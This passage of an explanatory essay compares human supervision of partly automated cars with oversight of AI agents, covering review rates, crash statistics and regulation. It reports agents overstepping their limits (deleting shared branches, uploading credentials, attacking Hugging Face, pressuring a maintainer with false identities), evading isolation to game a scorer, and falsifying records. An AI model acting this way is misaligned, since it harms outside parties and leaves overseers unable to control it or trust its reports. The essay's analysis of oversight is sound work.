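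Experienced users may become complacent, since hundreds of successful sessions give them less reason to expect trouble. Anthropic favors the interpretation that they stop approving each step but watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical, noting that these users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

The reasons for interrupting are inconclusive. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, which fits Anthropic's interpretation. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would require more interruptions even if they were watching less closely. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it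 more from the start.

The experiment with dangerous commands makes Anthropic's reading more plausible in one respect. If people who approve each step catch only one dangerous command in seven, they lose little when they stop approving each step. But the experiment doesn't show that people catch more by watching and interrupting. To find out, researchers would have to count the harmful actions that each group of users failed to stop, but the autonomy study counted only approvals and interruptions.

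The length of an agent's turns also affects how closely people can supervise it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for a user to follow, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand ran for over 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as three months before. Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Like a Level 3 car's alerts, these questions are useful but limited, because an agent won't ask about a misunderstanding it hasn't detected.

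### Twice the code and fewer comments

Reviewing finished work is the main human check in the third arrangement. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how review changed at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3, and by the end of the study period the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

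| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | about 19% | about 84% |

The decline could have happened without individual reviewers becoming complacent. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. Late in the period, the company also began accepting some changes with only automatic approval.

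The obvious signs of poor quality didn't get worse. Developers merged 85% of pull requests at the end, compared with 91% before, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The results could also look like this if the reviews the company stopped doing had caught very little, or if people had kept reviewing the changes that most needed it.

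But developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and a security hole or badly organised code can go unnoticed for years. Unlike the MASAI trial, He's study had no follow-up to find what reviewers had overlooked, and the team say their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate stays flat. If the company makes three times as many changes and the same share go wrong, its customers encounter about three times as many faults. The team estimated that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers could match a change to its follow-up only by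 author and project, not by file.

After the company set its target, AI-written code was as likely as other code to get a human review when the researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month. It drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined reviews by someone other than the author across 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI got such a review, and the rate for those with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive people may have caused it. Among people who ran many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%, or to 40% in projects that stayed active throughout. Their rate was already low, at about 50%, in early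 2024, before such agents were in use.

### What agents did that nobody asked for

A real case at Anthropic resembles Ben's lost addresses. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent deleted branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. The case comes from an internal Anthropic log that also includes an attempt to alter a live database and the upload of an engineer's login credentials to an internal computing cluster. The company attributes these cases to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but took more initiative than the user wanted.

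A more serious case occurred in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. Its staff ran agents through a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. In ten runs, agents also acted against real people or organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of harm.

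The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, with both GPT-5.6 Sol actions coming from the same run. These proportions can't be used as failure rates for ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty instruction made the task look impossible by permitted means. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents reused material left by earlier ones. Scientific American notes that the agents did not break out of AISI's test environment.

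The actions began on 25 July, but staff didn't notice them until the 28th, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. They then stopped every run within about an hour. Because nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, the check that worked in the worst case was a stranger who read a proposed change and objected to it.

### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skill. They were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt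 (2026), who work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also got into OpenAI's internal systems.

The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get passing marks on tasks they couldn't solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer was simpler than the agents believed, and the attack did not improve their scores. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

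People had several chances to stop this.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Those who later handle the July security incident don't learn how significant this is |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | Staff make repairs, and testing resumes |
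| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't detect it |
| 19 July | Another alert | OpenAI starts stopping the runs and links them to the attack the next day |

In Wickens's terms, the people who saw the early signs noticed a problem but didn't understand it. More alerts of the same kind might not have helped. OpenAI says that staff dealing with the July incident fixed the damage without realizing that agents were cooperating.

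The incident also shows the risk of treating copies of an agent as independent. These agents shared the same flaws and recruited one another. Of the 533 active on the message board once the attack was under way, over 90% quickly joined in. That is much worse than 533 separate decisions, because one agent's bad idea spread to most of the group.

It is uncertain how far this applies to products on sale, because the agent mainly responsible was an internal research model and OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the tendency to compromise computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold in the set-up that ChatGPT users get. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and the quoted finding doesn't specify how often the tendency falls that much. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had access to over a thousand full transcripts,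 but they didn't examine how OpenAI had handled the incident.

### How far does the comparison with driving hold?

AI agents closely resemble other partly automated systems in some ways but not in others. The similarities are that programmers approve more automatically as they gain experience, testers miss dangerous commands more often as a session goes on, and the person in charge may learn of a problem too late to prevent it.

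A robotaxi's maker can draw its operating domain on a map, but an AI agent's domain is whatever its permissions let it reach, which may include email, databases and the open internet. AISI gave its agents internet access to download tools, and some used it to contact strangers. In OpenAI's case, the agents went beyond the limits the company had set, so even well-defined limits may not describe where an agent will operate.

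Agents also have no standard unit, like the mile for cars, for comparing how often they cause harm. In an invented example, two agents each take ten harmful actions. The first completes 1,000 tasks in 200 small steps each, and the second completes 2,000 tasks in 20 larger steps each. The first agent is five times as safe per step, but the second is twice as safe per task. Anthropic notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent, and that it can't reliably tell which requests from its business customers belong to the same piece of work. There is also no counterpart for agents to the federal crash-reporting order. METR has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

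Speed makes supervision difficult with both cars and AI agents, but the problem is larger with agents. A Level 2 driver may have two seconds to react to one car. A person following the OpenAI agents' message board would have had to read about ten messages or files a minute, day and night, for five days. A single command can also have large effects. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to shut down programs on about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed work in progress on hundreds of processors. The automatic check blocked it. OpenAI concluded that safeguards have to work at the speed of the agents, which in practice means that software will do most of the monitoring.

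The biggest difference is that agents sometimes go against their instructions to get a better score. The Waymo cars that passed school buses had misjudged the situation, whereas many of OpenAI's agents attacked another company even though they recognised that this was outside their task. Hägele's team had noted that systematic error could dominate in models trained towards a badly specified goal. The attack looks like an example, since OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating.

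An AI agent's errors may not be independent of its supervisor's checks, because the agent can falsify the record she reviews. A car that misreads a lane marking doesn't tamper with its crash data. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. The falsification was aimed at the automatic scorer, not people, but a person who reviews the work afterwards relies on the same record.

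Agents are easier to supervise than cars in one important respect, because most of their actions can be undone, whereas a collision can't. Programmers keep every earlier version of their code and can restore it in seconds. They can also try a change on a copy of the website before customers see it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. So Ben can reasonably let an agent edit code without asking him first, provided he reviews the result and the agent can't access the live customer data.

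The 0.8% figure calls for caution because Claude made the classifications itself, looking at one action at a time. At the average rate, a task with 200 actions would include one or two that nobody can undo, although such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work. Undoing a change also requires someone to notice that it was wrong, and at the company in He's study, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes than before. Isolation helps only if it holds, which it didn't at OpenAI.

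Most of this evidence also comes from programming, where work is easiest to check because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic points out that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it. A reviewer who approves an agent's draft contract without comment may have no test that would catch a mistake, and the client may not discover it until the contract is in dispute.

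## What evidence could justify removing the human?

A company that wants to remove the human supervisor has to predict how its machine will perform without one, usually from the machine's record under supervision. Carmakers have approached that decision in different ways, which don't all produce the same evidence.

### Three routes

Tesla sells supervised automation and keeps improving it, aiming for a system that drivers eventually don't have to watch. Its best argument is scale, because its customers drive enough miles to encounter very rare situations while a driver is there to deal with them. Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026) quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, as saying in April that customers were close to 10 billion miles on FSD. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in January that safe unsupervised driving would take about 10 billion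 miles of training data, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin* (2026).

Mileage is a poor measure of safety, though. Salkunrakentaja points out that Waymo was already crashing less often than human drivers after 127 million driverless miles, which was under 2% of Tesla's supervised total at the time. Waymo's cars have laser sensors and detailed maps and work in smaller areas, so this doesn't show that Tesla's miles are worthless. The most damaging evidence against Tesla's approach would be a miss rate that rises faster than the software improves. Outsiders can't check this without a count of the errors that drivers caught.

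Waymo, following Google's early decision, skips the stage of having customers supervise the car. Trained employees test it first, then the company removes them within a small operating domain and later expands that domain. Safety doesn't depend on an owner who has stopped watching the road, and every mile driven without the employees is direct evidence of how the car drives alone. A crash rate that rose in new cities or on faster roads would be evidence against this approach, as the school-bus and closed-lane failures already are to some extent. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, calls Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but says the current data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

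A carmaker can also leave the person driving and use the machine as a backup, which keeps the driver in practice. Two such backups, emergency braking and the airliners' envelope protection, have the clearest safety records of any automation discussed so far. NHTSA estimated that requiring automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles would prevent 362 deaths and 24,000 injuries a year once fully phased in. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports that the agency has since delayed the deadline by two years.

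Those 362 deaths are only about 1% of the annual total, partly because many new cars already have the feature. A backup also leaves drunk drivers at the wheel, and they were involved in 11,904 of the 39,254 US road deaths in 2024. The case for a backup would weaken if evidence showed that drivers take more risks because they trust it, or that a driverless fleet keeps a much lower injury rate across ordinary roads and weather.

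Companies can mix these approaches. Tesla developed its software using miles driven by its customers but removed its monitors in small areas, much as Waymo did. For someone who drives everywhere, the backup is supported by the best evidence today. But neither a backup nor a supervised system produces driverless miles, so a company that wants to remove the human must eventually try it somewhere.

### How much does a clean record prove?

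Suppose a fleet drives n miles and injures nobody. If its true rate is r injuries per mile, the chance of that record is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn reaches 3. Any rate above 3/n would therefore make the record less than 5% likely, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the research organisation RAND, starts from a slightly different formula, C = 1 − Rⁿ, where R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure and C is the confidence a company can claim after n miles without one. Setting C at 95% gives almost exactly the same rule.

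Tesla's 3.11 million driverless miles without an injury give an upper bound of 0.96 injuries per million miles. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury collisions over that distance, or 2.9 per million miles, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). The next table shows how often human drivers would have avoided these outcomes by luck. The first three estimates are Tesla's, and the fourth uses NHTSA's (2026) national rate for 2025 of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles.

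| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Chance of none by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with an injury | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Collision with an air bag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 59% |
| Death | 0.03 | 97% |

The first two rows are good evidence for Tesla if its benchmark is fair. The third is weak evidence because human drivers would, more often than not, have hit no pedestrian or cyclist either. For deaths, the upper bound is 96 per 100 million miles, about 88 times the national rate, so the record provides almost no evidence about them.

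Tesla's count of zero also depends on its counting rule. According to Tesla Mag, the company counts injuries only when the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla therefore left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. Waymo counts injury crashes regardless of fault. Adding the omitted crash raises Tesla's upper bound to about 1.5 per million miles. This weakens Tesla's claim but does not overturn it, because the new bound is still only half of the company's figure for human drivers.

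### Hundreds of millions of miles for one comparison

Because deaths are so rare, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required distance grows as roads get safer, and is about 294 million miles at the rate of 1.02 that Potter gives for the first half of 2026.

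Waymo's 271.3 million miles by June 2026 come close to the original figure, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Most of Waymo's miles were also on city streets, but the software safety specialist Martyn Thomas wrote in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016) that a test fleet must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

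Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes far more driving, because a company would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles if its true death rate were 20% lower, and the test would still have only a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so it drove about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, 5 billion miles would take about 25 years.

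The 5 billion figure is large because it assumes only a small improvement over human drivers. By the same formula, a fleet with half the human death rate would need roughly 500 million miles, though the formula is unreliable with so few deaths. Measuring injuries should take fewer miles still. Paddock said in 2016 that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety, according to Automotive Fleet. That is right for deaths but too pessimistic for injuries and crashes, since a few million miles could be enough if none occur, according to her own paper.

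Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles in December 2026. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving. If it did, the supervised miles can't be counted toward the total for driverless cars.

### New cities, new software and shared bad days

The 3/n rule assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that failures happen independently. Neither assumption holds for a growing robotaxi fleet. Splitting the miles Tesla published in October into groups shows how quickly the evidence weakens as the groups get smaller. The upper bounds on the injury rate assume no injuries in any group.

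| Driverless miles | Distance | Upper bound on injuries per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.11 million | 0.96 |
| Austin | 2.12 million | 1.4 |
| Dallas | 608,000 | 4.9 |
| Miami | 46,000 | 65 |
| At night | 862,000 | 3.5 |
| In rain | 113,000 | 27 |

Of the separate groups, only Austin has enough miles to show a rate below the human figure of 2.9. The bound of 65 for Miami shows only that 46,000 miles are too few to rule out that the cars are dangerous there. Tesla could argue that its Austin record applies to other cities, which is plausible for ordinary streets but remains an assumption until the cars have driven there. Waymo publishes its results by city, so outsiders can check this assumption in each one.

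Updates cause a similar problem, because miles driven before an update are evidence about the old software. Tesla plans a version of FSD with roughly ten times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). The company expects work on that version to let its robotaxis run all night instead of stopping at 10 p.m. Resetting the mile count to zero after every update would be too harsh, since a new version probably keeps most of what the old one did well. But an update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, so no number of earlier miles could have put a limit on how often it would occur.

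Common-cause failures weaken this calculation, and adding more cars doesn't fix the problem. If the main danger is an event that makes many cars fail on the same day, such as a flood or a faulty update, the relevant count is days, not miles. Tesla's figures cover 270 days, so even if no such event occurred, the upper bound is 3/270 per day, or about four bad days a year. Ten times as many cars would have driven ten times as many miles over the same 270 days, but the bound would be the same.

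### Why supervised miles can't settle it

A supervised record measures the machine and the person together, so a clean record is weaker evidence about the machine when the person catches more of its errors. If a fleet drives 10 million supervised miles without an injury, the upper bound on the injury rate for car and driver together is 0.3 per million miles. The car alone could be causing up to 3 dangerous errors per million miles if its drivers catch 90% of them, or up to 30 if they catch 99%.

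Tesla concedes that its comparison of supervised driving with the US average rests on assumptions that could push the average up or down. Even with better assumptions, the comparison wouldn't show how much of the result is due to the human drivers. A company can estimate their contribution by recording every takeover and simulating what the car would have done otherwise, as Waymo did for its early test fleet. This is the most useful evidence a company can gather before removing the supervisor, but it misses problems that begin after the car has stopped, such as blocking an ambulance, which a supervisor would have resolved by moving the car.

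### Do reminders and lockouts work?

While a driver still supervises the car, the carmaker can try to lower their miss rate. Most Level 2 cars remind inattentive drivers to pay attention, then warn them more loudly, and some eventually lock them out of the system. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how 14 people who had never used such a system responded to Autopilot's reminders during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, the car measured attention only by force on the steering wheel.

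Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half came while they had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers usually responded within three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. By the fourth week, the drivers had learned how to satisfy the sensor, and escalations per mile had fallen by 64%. But first reminders had risen by 26%, and around the reminders the drivers were spending more time looking away, doing other things and driving with both hands off the wheel.

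Sixteen escalations ended with the driver locked out of the system for the rest of the trip, and one driver accounted for 12 of them. The lockouts evidently didn't deter that driver. With 14 people and no comparison group, the study can't show what would have happened without reminders.

Better reminders have not clearly solved the problem either. The same page reports a study of 29 people who each drove a Volvo for four weeks, some with updated attention reminders. While the automation was on, drivers with the update still spent more than 30% of the time doing something else. Unlike the other groups, they didn't become more distracted over the month, but the researchers couldn't attribute this to the update because they had recruited some groups differently. In an earlier study, ten Volvo drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start, according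 to corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

Cameras that track the driver's eyes should be harder to satisfy than a steering-wheel sensor. The IIHS, which rates these safeguards, asks that a system ensure the driver's eyes are on the road and her hands are on the wheel or ready to take it. But a camera can't measure whether she understands what she sees, and the Ford driver in San Antonio looked up twice before he hit the stopped Honda.

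### Letting the driver steer too

*Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (IIHS, 2024) reports the results of a survey of 1,260 owners of Level 2 cars. Mueller, an IIHS researcher, ran the survey to find out whether cooperative steering makes drivers more ready to act. Cooperative steering lets the driver adjust the car's position in the lane without switching the system off. The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat. In one, their car came up behind a pickup whose trailer was weaving in and out of its lane.

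| Situation | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would keep hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely | Similar |
| Passing a steady trailer close to the lane line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Passing a weaving trailer | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

The percentages compare owners of cooperative systems (Ford and Nissan) with owners of the others (General Motors and Tesla). Each pair included one brand that allows hands-free driving and one that doesn't, so hands-free driving is unlikely to explain the result. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) reports that most owners of all four brands believed their system was cooperative, so the design may shape drivers' habits without their knowing it. Mueller suggests that people stop intervening when they have to switch the system back on after each intervention.

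These are survey answers, not observed driving, and Tesla buyers may differ from Nissan buyers. Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* describes an earlier survey of about 600 owners, which found that Super Cruise and Autopilot users were more likely than ProPILOT users to look away or take their hands off the wheel. That fits Mueller's explanation but has the same weaknesses. A carmaker could test the explanation by randomly assigning one type of steering or the other to owners of the same model, then recording where they look and how soon they act. Shared steering is worth adopting anyway, because it would also prevent crashes like the 111 in which a Tesla driver apparently cancelled the steering by accident.

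### Planting errors to test the supervisor

Airport security software occasionally adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. This makes targets less rare, keeps staff searching and shows how many they miss. An employer could similarly plant errors in AI-written code or medical scans, provided that someone removes them afterwards.

By the same 3/n rule, a reviewer who catches all 60 planted errors has a miss rate below 5%, with 95% confidence, for errors of that kind. The kind matters because, as the fog-car example showed, errors planted evenly across easy and hard situations can make a poor supervisor look good. The safest source of errors to plant is a list of mistakes the machine has actually made, though it will omit those nobody has noticed. A carmaker can't responsibly steer a customer towards a barrier on the road to see whether she reacts. It could run such tests in a simulator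 or on a closed track, but drivers are probably more alert there than after months of commuting.

### What the law demands before the human leaves

The test in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is whether a car can drive safely and legally with nobody watching it in order to intervene. The safety principles under the Act must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than the average driver's, but it can't be expressed as a crash rate without mileage data for careful drivers, which is missing.

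UN Regulation 157, which many countries use to approve cars, covers Level 3 lane keeping, so the driver has to stay in her seat. A manufacturer must show that the car can prompt the driver to take over and can stop by itself if she doesn't respond. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation and sent it for a vote due that June. The draft would require a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), audits of the company, tests, and monitoring after the cars go on sale.

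California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and offering cars to the public. Waymo recorded more than 13 million test miles in the state before it received its commercial driverless permit, while Tesla has recorded 562 since 2016, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026). Teslarati reports that Tesla still keeps monitors in its San Francisco Bay Area cars because of California's permit rules, after removing them from most of its other operations.

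In 2025, the California DMV proposed requiring at least 50,000 test miles before cars enter each new stage. Even with no crashes, that distance would show only that the rate was below 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate for police-reported crashes in the IIHS study. The requirement could reveal a very dangerous system, but meeting it wouldn't prove that a system is safe. Safety therefore depends heavily on the state's power to suspend permits or ban cars from freeways. Kalra and Paddock recommended this kind of adaptable regulation because companies can't prove safety by test driving before release.

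Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The Act largely leaves cars to vehicle-approval law.

| Rule | What it demands | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Safe and legal driving with nobody monitoring | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
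| UN Regulation 157 | A car that can hand over, or stop if the driver doesn't respond | In force since 2021 |
| California permits | Approval at each stage, from test driver to public service | In force, with new rules adopted in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Effective human oversight for as long as the system is in use | Does not apply yet |

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. Awareness alone probably won't help much, since the clinicians in the chest X-ray study followed wrong advice despite a warning. An employer could test its overseers by planting errors for them to catch, but Article 14 doesn't specify how many they may miss.
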